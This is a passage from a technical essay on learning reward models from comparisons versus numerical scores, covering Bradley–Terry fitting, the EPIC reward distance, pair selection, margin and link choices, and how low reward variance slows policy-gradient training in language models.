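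The robotics result is surprising because the scores were exact and contained more information than the choices. The researchers attribute it to the robots' rewards, which varied so much in scale that the totals were hard to fit. Suppose a reward model is off by 10% on every segment. A segment with a total of 100 then adds 10² = 100 to the squared error, while one with a total of 1 adds 0.01. Training will mostly correct the errors on large totals, even if the current policy only produces segments with small totals. The Bradley–Terry loss is less sensitive to scale. The size of its gradient with respect to the gap between two segments' predicted totals is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, which is at most 1.

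The Atari results fit this explanation. The researchers clipped the Atari rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only their sign, and comparisons no longer had a consistent advantage. They couldn't do the same with the robots' rewards, because the size of those rewards matters for learning. But the Atari experiments also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and almost eight times as many labels, so clipping may not be why the advantage disappeared. A cleaner test would rescale the robots' totals to a common range before fitting them.

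If the explanation is right, the score-fitted rewards did worse because they were inaccurate, not because they were harder to optimize. The experiment measured only how well the final agents did under the target reward, which depends on both how accurate the learned reward is and how hard it is to optimize.

### Comparisons against the target itself

The same paper also compared agents trained on learned rewards with agents trained on the target reward. In the best-known result, robots did slightly better with 1,400 comparisons than with the target reward. Besides better shaping, Christiano and colleagues mention two other possible explanations, the relative scale of the rewards and the *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random so that it keeps exploring. The researchers adjusted this bonus for the robotics tasks because an agent whose reward keeps changing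 may otherwise explore too little. They also normalized the learned reward. Either change could have helped the agents even if the learned reward was no better in any other way. Training on the target reward with the same bonus and normalization would show how much of the advantage remains.

Shaping is a more convincing explanation when people give the labels. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, human labels worked significantly better than program labels, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. People rewarded any progress toward passing, and the resulting agent beat the one trained on the game's own score. These advantages come from human judgment, though, and not necessarily from comparisons, since a person who gave scores might also have rewarded progress.

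Results in the other Atari games were less favorable. With 3,300 program-generated comparisons, agents matched or came close to those trained on the target in Beam Rider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents never caught up but still improved a lot. They often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored about 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. Since more labels helped so much in Breakout, at least part of the shortfall there probably came from a poorly fitted reward rather than difficulty optimizing it.

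We also can't attribute the less stable training on the robotics tasks to comparisons. The reward model kept changing while the agent trained, and a model fitted to scores would have kept changing too.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

We can't tell from agents' returns whether a learned reward is wrong or just hard to optimize. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares two reward functions without training an agent. The distance is zero if the rewards differ only by a positive scale and potential shaping.

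The calculation starts by removing any shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step out of state s when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and let M be the average of m(s) over randomly drawn states. The calculation replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) with

$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma M.$$

If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward of every step out of s falls by 1. R(s,a,s′) and m(s) fall equally, so the change cancels when the formula subtracts m(s) from R(s,a,s′). The potential of s′ cancels in the same way against γm(s′). The last term removes any constant.

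The next step is to choose a set of steps on which to compare the two rewards, called the *coverage distribution*. It might consist of the steps that a random policy takes. The correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over these steps is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. The distance is then

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

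Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for one reward, its loss under the other is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the other reward and K is at least 1 and grows if the coverage distribution rarely includes the steps that good policies take. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.0687, it is at least 110 times the typical reward. An agent that got the typical reward at every step forever would have a return of only 100 times that amount, so the bound would allow it to lose everything.

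The measured distance between two rewards can depend heavily on which steps it is measured on. Mirage is a reward designed to equal the target except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the target was only 0.017 on steps from a random policy, which rarely goes near that spot, but 0.397 on steps from a mixture of random and expert behavior. Agents trained on Mirage did find the spot, and their average return under the target was −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the target itself.

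A low EPIC distance is evidence that a reward has the right optimum, but it can't show that the reward is easy to optimize. The sparse and dense rewards in the corridor differ only by shaping, so the EPIC distance between them is zero, even though Q-learning is much faster on the dense one.

### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues used EPIC to compare reward models in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They fitted one reward model to the exact reward of each step and another to comparisons of five-step clips. They then trained new agents on each reward with PPO, using nine seeds, and graded the agents under the target reward. They repeated the training and grading in a test maze with the wall moved, without refitting the reward models. The table gives EPIC distances from the target, multiplied by 1,000, and average returns with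 95% confidence intervals.

| Reward used for training | Distance, random policy's steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 (−6.04 to −4.46) | −6.59 (−7.14 to −5.82) |
| Score-fitted | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 (−6.26 to −4.70) | −6.30 (−6.83 to −5.63) |
| Comparison-fitted | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 (−5.90 to −5.26) | −5.04 (−5.22 to −4.88) |

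The comparison-fitted reward was about twice as far from the target as the other learned reward on the random policy's steps, and three times as far on the expert's. Both rewards were still very close to the target. The distances on the random policy's steps, 0.0358 and 0.0687, correspond to correlations of 0.997 and 0.991. In the original maze, the returns from the two learned rewards differed by 0.10, far less than the uncertainty.

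In the test maze, agents trained on the comparison-fitted reward did better than agents trained on either the score-fitted reward or the target, with no overlap between the confidence intervals. Apart from small effects of discounting, no policy can earn a higher return under the target than the target's own optimal policy. The agents trained on the target must therefore have fallen short of that optimum, and PPO got closer to it with the comparison-fitted reward. The returns were also less spread out, with an interval 0.34 wide for the comparison-fitted reward, compared with 1.32 for the target.

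In this maze, the reward fitted to comparisons was easier to optimize. We can't use EPIC to explain why, because it discards scale and shaping, the two most obvious candidates. Gleave and colleagues found that the strength of the penalty on the comparison model's outputs mainly determined the scale of those outputs, so perhaps that scale worked well with PPO.

This result doesn't show that comparisons are better in general. The researchers wanted to evaluate EPIC, not methods of reward learning, and they tuned the two methods separately. The score-fitted model trained on 10 million steps and the comparison-fitted model on 5 million. Five million steps are enough for 500,000 pairs of five-step clips, so both models had far more data than the 700 labels used in the 2017 robotics tasks. The nine seeds also repeat only the agent's training, not the reward model's, so another reward model fitted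 to new comparisons might have done worse.

### Fitting scores or fitting their differences

An engineer who has numerical scores can still fit them in pairs, by training on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues analyze this method, *value difference regression*, and compare it with *value regression*, which fits each score separately. Both methods retain how much better one answer is than another, so any difference between them comes from the pairing and not from reducing scores to a choice.

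Pairing helps if something about the prompt raises or lowers all of its scores and the reward model can't represent that effect. Suppose a very simple reward model considers only the length of an answer, and has these four answers to learn from:

| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 8 |
| Easy | 2 | 9 |
| Hard | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | 4 | 3 |

For both prompts, the answer that is longer by 1 scores higher by 1. But the hard prompt has longer answers and lower scores, so the straight line that best fits all four scores falls by 2.2 for each unit of length. Value regression would therefore wrongly give the shorter answer a higher score for both prompts. Value difference regression uses only the differences within each prompt, which are 1 in length and 1 in score, so it finds the correct slope of +1. Lee and colleagues write the reward as f(x,a) + b(x), where x is the prompt and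 a is the answer. The disturbance b(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

But subtraction also discards useful information. Suppose the two prompts are equally hard, and each score contains independent noise with variance σ². The variance of the estimated slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared deviations in length. Value regression measures these deviations from the overall average of 2.5, and their squares add up to 5. Value difference regression in effect measures them from each prompt's own average, and their squares add up to only 1, so its slope has five times the variance. If both answers to each prompt had the same length, value difference regression couldn't estimate the slope at all, while value regression still could by comparing answers to different prompts.

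Lee and colleagues prove versions of both effects. When the model can't represent a disturbance, their error bound for value regression includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data, while their bound for value difference regression has no such term. For linear reward models without a disturbance, which method has the better bound depends on how much the answers to the same prompt differ in the features that matter.

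They also varied the two effects in a simulation with 200 contexts (the equivalent of prompts) and eight sampled actions for each. The reward depended on one feature of the action, and only 2% of the samples had the less common value of that feature. They measured how much reward the chosen actions lost compared with the best ones. Value regression lost 0.004 less without a disturbance, but value difference regression lost 0.019 less with a disturbance of 0.5 and 0.25 less with a disturbance of 2. Pairing therefore did little harm without a disturbance and helped much more with a large one, except when the less common value never appeared in the data. In that case, pairing lost 0.84 more reward than value regression without a disturbance and 0.57 more with the largest one.

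Their test on language-model answers is more realistic. They took 1,000 prompts with 1,000 answers each, scored the answers with three existing reward models, and fitted linear functions to a language model's internal representation of the answers. They then used the fitted functions to pick the best of 1,000 answers for each of 200 held-out prompts. When each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers, value difference regression picked better answers for all three reward models. With 512 answers per prompt, it reduced the loss by 10% to 24%. With fewer than 64, the advantage was inconsistent, and many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt.

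Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same tradeoff holds when the labels are choices instead of scores. A prompt-only disturbance cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss too, but a choice doesn't record how much better one response is than the other. In one small test, they turned scores for steps of mathematical reasoning into binary preferences. With linear reward models, a search guided by the comparison-fitted model solved 16 of 100 competition problems, and one guided by the score-fitted model solved 15. With small neural networks, the figures were 13 and 10. Each method had only one search run, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiments also used the learned rewards only to select answers or steps, not to train a policy.

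### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Language-model developers mostly train reward models on comparisons. Lambert notes that even when people indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, for example on an eight-point scale, developers have often reduced this to a binary label. But models trained on ratings have led RewardBench several times, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

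The two approaches are hard to compare fairly because most datasets contain only one kind of label. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds for the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale and then chose the better of the two, marking it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on these labels, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

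| Labels used to train the reward model | RewardBench accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into weighted choices | 92.9 |

The weighted version multiplies a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference. The model trained with it scored within 0.3 points of the one trained on ratings, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the model uses all the information in them. But a different loss that also used the strengths scored only 91.5, so the way the loss uses them matters too. The small differences in the table are uncertain because the researchers used RewardBench itself to choose which saved version of each model to report. They still kept the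 weighted loss for conventional reward models trained on the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

Comparisons also captured preferences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Unlike a program's exact scores, a person's ratings on a five-point scale don't determine the result of every comparison. This would explain why training on annotators' actual choices after training on the ratings improved accuracy, while converting the ratings into choices did not.

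RewardBench measures only whether a model ranks answers correctly. Finding out which reward is easier to optimize requires training policies on both, and the closest test in the paper isn't fair. With PPO, the best reward model raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 55.7 to 58.6, while an older reward model trained on ratings lowered it to 49.3. But the older model started from a weaker language model and had a RewardBench accuracy of only 88.8%, and its policy had one round of PPO instead of two. The best reward model had also learned from ratings before it learned from comparisons.

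The choice of algorithm made a much bigger difference. With the same reward model, a simpler policy gradient method called REINFORCE reached 85.0 on Arena Hard. It sampled four answers per prompt and reduced each answer's reward by the average reward of the other three. Wang and colleagues suspect PPO did worse because its second network, which predicts the average reward, introduced bias and instability.

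The reward model's scale may have contributed to PPO's difficulty. Its outputs on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse, so a reward was meaningful only in comparison with those of other answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE compares answers to the same prompt, which cancels any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, while PPO's second network has to predict that part. But that network started as a copy of the reward model, so it didn't have to learn this from scratch, and REINFORCE also used four times as many answers per training step. Running both algorithms on the reward model trained only on ratings, whose outputs typically stay between 0 and 4, would show whether PPO's difficulty had anything to do with comparisons.

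## How the loss and the choice of pairs set the spacing between rewards

Comparison labels contain only wins, losses and ties, so fitting a reward model has to turn them into distances between rewards. For example, the lowest output of HelpSteer2-Preference's best reward model on RewardBench is −33.5, but no annotator supplied a number near that. The distances between rewards determine the sizes of the advantages that a policy gradient uses.

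### From win rates to distances

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the judge prefers the better item. A rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10. At 99% the gap is 4.60, and at 99.9% it is 6.91. The rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the gap, more than twice as much as the rise from 50% to 75%.

This makes large gaps hard to measure. If the gap grows by a small amount δ, the rate changes by only p(1 − p)δ. A single label, counted as 1 or 0, varies around p with variance p(1 − p). The information that one label carries about the gap is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

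$$\frac{\left(p(1-p)\right)^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

At a rate of 50% this is 0.25, and at 99% it is 0.0099, about 25 times less. The table shows how many labels on the same pair it takes to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1.

| Preference rate | Gap | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 533 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | about 10,100 |
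| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.001 | about 100,100 |

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the easy pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either is. Numerical scores don't have this problem. If each score contains independent noise with variance σ², the difference between two scores has variance 2σ² whether the true gap is 0 or 7.

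Intermediate items can help in estimating a large gap, because the odds multiply along a chain. Suppose the judge prefers A to D 99.9% of the time, and B and C fall between them so that each step is a 91% preference, or odds of 10 to 1. With the same total number of labels, adding the three smaller gaps gives an estimate with about one-ninth the variance of comparing A with D directly.

The closest pairs aren't always the best to label. In a reward model that is linear in some features, the information a label gives about the weights is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in features, where p is the probability that the judge picks the better item. A pair of near-identical items therefore gives almost no information either. With a single feature, the product is largest at a reward gap of 2.4, where the judge picks the better item 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for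 choosing pairs on two datasets and three language models, and two rules from classical experimental design did best.

### When every label agrees

The table assumes that the judge sees the same pair many times. In large-scale RLHF, the judge typically sees each comparison only once (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, *ResponseRank*, 2025). The observed rate is then either 0% or 100%, and the formula gives an infinite gap.

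For one pair with one label, the loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap in the winner's favor. The loss keeps falling as g grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The gradient's size, 1/(1 + e^g), shrinks as the gap grows, so training widens the gap more and more slowly. If gradient descent adjusts the gap directly with a step size of 0.1, the gap reaches 1 after 27 steps, 4.6 after about 1,000 and 6.9 after about 10,000. The label never changes, so the final gap depends only on when the engineer stops training.

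A penalty on large gaps keeps the learned gap finite, but the size of the gap then depends on the strength of the penalty. Adding λg²/2 to this loss produces a gap of 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001.

The same thing happens with many items. Ford proved in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry estimates are all finite unless the items can be split into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. Butler and Whelan (2000) build on this condition in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. An item that never loses forms such a group by itself, and Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that its best-fitting score is infinite. If a program labels the comparisons without error, such a split always exists, apart from ties.

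A neural reward model has the same problem, even though it has no separate score for each item. If it ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so the loss has no minimum at any finite scale. A smaller network that can't fit all the labels does have such a minimum, because the loss on the pairs it ranks wrongly rises as the gaps grow.

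Engineers choose the regularization for reasons other than the spacing between rewards. Christiano and colleagues adjusted theirs to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This is a sensible way to control overfitting, but it also affects the spacing between the rewards the agent trains on.

None of this matters much to someone who only wants a ranking. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, restores finite estimates with a small perturbation ε and finds that the ranking is robust to the size of ε. The distances between the estimates, however, depend on ε. In the simplest version, both items in a pair get an extra fraction ε of a win, so a single victory gives a gap of log((1 + ε)/ε), which is 2.4 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01.

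*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores to small groups of runs by software-engineering agents, with a squared penalty on the scores that directly affects the rewards. A group of eight runs gets 20 comparisons, so each run takes part in about five. A run that wins all five would have an infinite score without the penalty, so the penalty's strength largely determines the gap between that run's score and the others.

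### Which pairs the judge sees

Butler and Whelan show that if no chain of wins connects two items in either direction, every win probability from 0 to 1 between them fits the data equally well. More labels of the same kind don't narrow that range. Answers to different prompts normally have no such chain between them, because judges only compare answers to the same prompt.

A neural reward model still scores every answer, including answers that no chain of comparisons connects. Sun et al. (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish estimating a separate score for each item from Bradley–Terry *regression*, which predicts scores from learned features of the items. Reward models use regression, so the gap between the scores of two unconnected answers depends on the features they share with answers that judges did compare. Comparing answers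 across prompts would connect answers to different prompts, and Shen and colleagues found that it made labeling significantly more efficient. But people may find it awkward to decide whether a decent answer to a hard question beats an excellent answer to an easy one.

The reward gaps between answers of similar quality depend on whether the dataset includes pairs of such answers. If every pair contains one good answer and one terrible answer, the reward model can get all the labels right without learning to distinguish two good answers. Once the policy produces mostly good answers, the reward variance depends on the gaps between them.

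The choice of pairs affects even well-measured gaps if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the judge exactly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers judges who notice some differences more easily than others. In one example, items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but prefers B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. With unlimited labels, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the engineer includes:

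| Pairs compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, equally often | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 |

In the last row, B gets the highest reward even though the judge prefers A to both B and C. No set of rewards can match all three rates, so the fit only approximates them, and B's high win rate over C raises B's reward.

Xing also shows that a 50–50 split may mean either that two items are equally good or that the judge missed an important difference between them, and we can't tell which from the labels. If limited attention halves the effective gap, a label carries only a quarter of the information about the true gap that the table above gives for the same observed rate.

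Xing analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no assignment of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The misfit is therefore real but small, and it may not come from limited attention, since pooling votes from different people on different prompts can also create cycles.

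### Changing the model of the judge

One remedy is to assume that the judge sometimes answers at random. The 10% rate that Christiano and colleagues used changes the predicted probability to 0.9σ(g) + 0.05, where σ is the logistic function, which keeps it below 95%. If people pick the better clip 94% of the time, the ordinary formula gives a gap of 2.75 and the adjusted one gives 4.49. If they pick it 97% of the time, no finite gap is large enough under the adjusted formula. The adjustment is right for a judge who answers at random one time in ten, but it stretches the large gaps for a more careful judge. It also doesn't stop the gaps from growing without limit when all the labels agree.

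Another remedy subtracts a *margin* m from the gap before applying the logistic function, so the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−(g − m))). After long training, this adds about m to the gap. The engineer can use a larger margin when the judge called one option much better than when the judge called it slightly better, but then somebody has to choose how large a margin "much better" should get.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use a minimum margin in their linear program for judges who never err. Each winner must be ahead by at least ε, ties must be exact, and the absolute values of the weights must sum to at most B. These conditions limit the gaps between rewards but don't determine their exact sizes.

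### Adding information about strength

The remedies so far work with the same labels. Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank also uses evidence of how strong each preference was, such as how many annotators agreed or how quickly they answered. It sorts comparisons by that evidence and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to stronger preferences, without specifying how much larger. When it uses response times, it only ranks comparisons by the same annotator against each other, because some people generally answer faster than others.

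The results depend heavily on the kind of evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues used a dataset with four annotations per pair and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. Using agreement between annotators worked best, raising accuracy by 3.0 points over the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, but it was expensive because it needed four people per pair. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications. In small tests on simulated control tasks, the policies generally improved too, but the differences were often within the confidence intervals.

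Engineers can also get some of this information from ordinary labels by choosing the pairs differently. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) build ranked lists of segments. To place a new segment, the judge compares it with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. The reward model then trains on every pair in the list. If C is above B and B is above A, the reward gap between C and A has to be larger than the gap between C and B or the gap between B and A.

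Their method, LiRE, also replaces the logistic function. It makes all rewards positive and assumes that

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{R(A)}{R(A) + R(B)}.$$

The odds are now the ratio of the two totals instead of depending on their difference. If the worse segment has a total of 1, the better one has a total of 3 at a preference rate of 75% and 99 at a rate of 99%. The gaps are 2 and 98 instead of 1.10 and 4.60, so this *linear* link spreads out the rewards of the best segments. LiRE limits each step's reward to between 0 and 2, which also limits the ratios.

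Choi and colleagues tested both changes on simulated robot-arm tasks, using 500 program-generated labels and six random seeds. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded behavior. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Pairs | Link | Box-close | Dial-turn | Lever-pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Logistic | 10.3 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| From ranked lists | Logistic | 22.7 | 65.9 | 57.9 |
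| Independent | Linear | 11.3 | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| From ranked lists | Linear | 51.5 | 79.1 | 95.7 |
| None (target reward) | None | 93.4 | 75.4 | 98.5 |

Changing only the link raised success on dial-turn from 50% to 77%, about the same as training on the target reward. The labels can't show which link is correct, because a program that picks the larger total gives the same answers under both. The improvement is some of the best evidence that how a loss converts labels into distances affects training. But the new link may also have changed which segments the reward model ranks higher, so spacing may not explain all of the improvement.

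On box-close, the link alone made almost no difference. Even the full method was far behind the target reward until the number of labels doubled to 1,000, when it reached 89%. On another task, pressing a button behind a wall, agents trained with LiRE succeeded 79% of the time with 500 labels, compared with 56% for agents trained on the target reward.

To build a ranked list, the judge has to compare each new segment several times, so the same number of labels covers fewer segments. With 500 labels, LiRE covered about 237 different segments, while independent pairs would have covered 1,000. LiRE also assumes that preferences are transitive, and one wrong answer can put a segment in the wrong part of the list. On lever-pull, however, LiRE with 30% of the labels flipped still did better than independent pairs with no label errors when both used the linear link.

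### A reward model that stopped learning

*Residual Reward Models* describes a case where switching to comparisons stopped a reward model from learning. The researchers trained it on 50 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm pressing a button, then switched to the Bradley–Terry loss after 400,000 steps. The norm of the reward model's gradient immediately fell to near zero, and the agent's success rate stalled at 20%.

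The paper attributes this to the change of loss. According to the paper, the first stage used squared error, and the two losses produce gradients of different scale and direction. This is a little puzzling, because adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method it names for the first stage, ordinarily trains a classifier rather than minimizing squared error. The timing suggests that the switch played a part, but no experiment isolates what made the gradient vanish, and a different scale or direction doesn't by itself explain a gradient of almost zero.

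One possible cause is that the gaps were already too large. The segments were 50 steps long, so an advantage of 0.1 per step adds up to a gap of 5. For such a pair, the gradient with respect to the gap is 0.007 if the judge agrees with the model and 0.993 if it disagrees. Large gaps could therefore explain the collapse only if the model already ranked nearly all the pairs correctly.

Another possibility is that the first stage left the network's units in a flat region, where changing the weights hardly changes the output. The success of the paper's own method makes this somewhat more likely. That method keeps the same imitation reward r₀ fixed and trains a new network r′ to correct it:

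$$R(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0(s,a)).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum, so if large gaps in r₀ had flattened the loss, the new network should have had trouble learning too. The agent reached 100% success, which is evidence against this explanation, but only suggestive evidence because the two reward models trained on different segments. Recording the gaps and the ranking accuracy at the moment of the switch would help settle the question, as would shrinking the pre-trained rewards before switching.

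The residual design also helps with the spacing problem. The paper derives it by assuming that the true reward is probably close to r₀, which leads to a penalty on the square of r′. Where the comparisons contain no information, this penalty would keep r′ near zero, so r₀ would set the spacing. In practice, the researchers replaced the penalty with a limit of −1 to 1 on r′ at each step. The limit stops r′ from diverging but doesn't pull it toward zero, so r′ can still be arbitrary on behavior that nobody compared.

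The fixed part can come from demonstrations, a simple formula such as the negative distance from the robot's hand to an object, or code written by a language model. On a real robot arm, policies trained with a distance formula and comparisons moved an object to a target in 95% of trials. Policies trained on comparisons alone, using the standard method PEBBLE, never succeeded. On two easier tasks, policies trained with the formula and comparisons reached final success rates of 100% and 95%, compared with 95% and 90% for PEBBLE.

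The method also needed fewer labels. With 5 comparisons per round instead of 50, PEBBLE fell below 60% success on the button task, while the versions with a formula or language-model code stayed at 85% or more. The agent learned to press the button even with the formula's sign reversed. The correcting network receives r₀ as an input, so it can learn that lower values go with preferred behavior. On a door-unlocking task, however, the agent learned more slowly with the reversed formula than with PEBBLE.

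PEBBLE started without a reward, so most of these results show the value of starting with a rough one. Only the button experiment with the imitation reward compares fine-tuning a reward model with leaving it fixed and adding a correction.

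## Why a correct ranking can still train slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a policy slowly if its *reward variance* is low. Reward variance is the variance of the rewards for answers that the current policy samples for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers.

### The gradient for three outputs

Suppose a policy chooses among a few outputs and has a separate parameter θᵢ for each. The softmax function turns these parameters into probabilities:

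$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Raising θᵢ slightly raises πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. The expected reward is V = Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ, so its gradient has the components

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_i \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - V).$$

Each component is the output's probability times its advantage. It is small if the output is rare or its reward is close to the average.

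In this example, the policy gives three outputs probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The table compares three sets of rewards that all rank the outputs in the same order.

| Rewards | Mean | Reward variance | Gradient | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.258 | 0.067 | −0.127, 0.120, 0.007 | 0.175 |
| 0, 0.01, 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 | −0.007, −0.002, 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.102 | 0.010 | −0.050, 0.049, 0.002 | 0.070 |

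Lowering the middle reward from 0.5 to 0.01 divides the variance by 7 and the gradient by 14. The last row has about the same variance as the middle row, but its gradient is more than five times larger. In the middle row, 99% of the variance comes from the rare output, whose low probability shrinks its part of the gradient. So a low variance guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when the variance is high.

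Suppose the target rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the policy follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. If training time is the learning rate times the number of steps, a policy trained on the target rewards takes about 6 units of time to raise its expected target reward from 0.26 to 0.4. A policy trained on rewards of 0, 0.01 and 1 takes about 67 units to make the same gain.

Later in training, the order reverses. The first policy improves by switching to the middle output, and soon almost all its outputs have a reward of 0.5, so its reward variance becomes very small. It takes several hundred units to reach an expected reward of 0.7, while the second policy takes about 73. Reward variance under the starting policy is therefore informative about the start of training, but much less so about the rest.

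### A bound for language models

A language model picks one token at a time, and its parameters affect all of its answers at once, so the formula for three outputs doesn't carry over directly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result. For a prompt x and rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,J \cdot \mathrm{Var}(x)^{1/3}.$$

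L is the number of tokens in an answer, and J is the most that a small change in the parameters can shift the scores that the softmax turns into token probabilities.

The proof divides the answers into those whose reward is within a distance c of the average and those further away. The first group contributes at most 2LJc to the gradient, because its rewards are nearly equal. By Chebyshev's inequality, the second group has total probability at most Var/c², so it contributes at most 4LJ·Var/c². Setting c to Var^(1/3) gives the bound.

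The average reward doesn't appear in this bound. If every likely answer to a prompt is equally bad, the gradient vanishes just as it does when every likely answer is perfect. The researchers proved a similar result for PPO. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

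The researchers then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no reward variance. In one of them, ToTTo, the model has to describe a table in a sentence. The untrained model often just continued the input text, so all its answers got about the same low reward.

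Reinforcement learning changed the average reward less for prompts whose rewards initially had a low standard deviation than for other prompts. In NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48. When the researchers trained the model to imitate correct answers instead, the correlation was only 0.05.

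Training might instead be slow because good answers are rare and the policy may never sample one, rather than because of low variance. To rule this out, the researchers used tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained image and text classifiers on several labels per example, most of them random. They then gave a reward of 1 for a single correct label and −1 for any other. If the correct label was not among the labels used in the first stage, almost all of the classifier's guesses got −1. Reinforcement learning made very slow progress on those examples even with exact gradients, while supervised training on them quickly reached the maximum reward.

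Raising the learning rate, making the outputs more random and adding an entropy bonus all failed to increase the reward on the three GRUE datasets with many low-variance prompts. A short period of supervised training before reinforcement learning helped, because it made better answers likely enough to be sampled. On NarrativeQA, supervised training on 1% of the labeled inputs for 40% of the usual steps led to 96% as much reward as full supervised training.

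None of these experiments used a reward learned from human comparisons. They show that low variance slows training, but not that fitting a reward to comparisons produces low variance.

### Why the gradient stays small

Training that starts with a small gradient can still be fast if the gradient grows quickly after a few steps. Whether that can happen depends on the higher derivatives of expected reward, which determine how fast the gradient changes.

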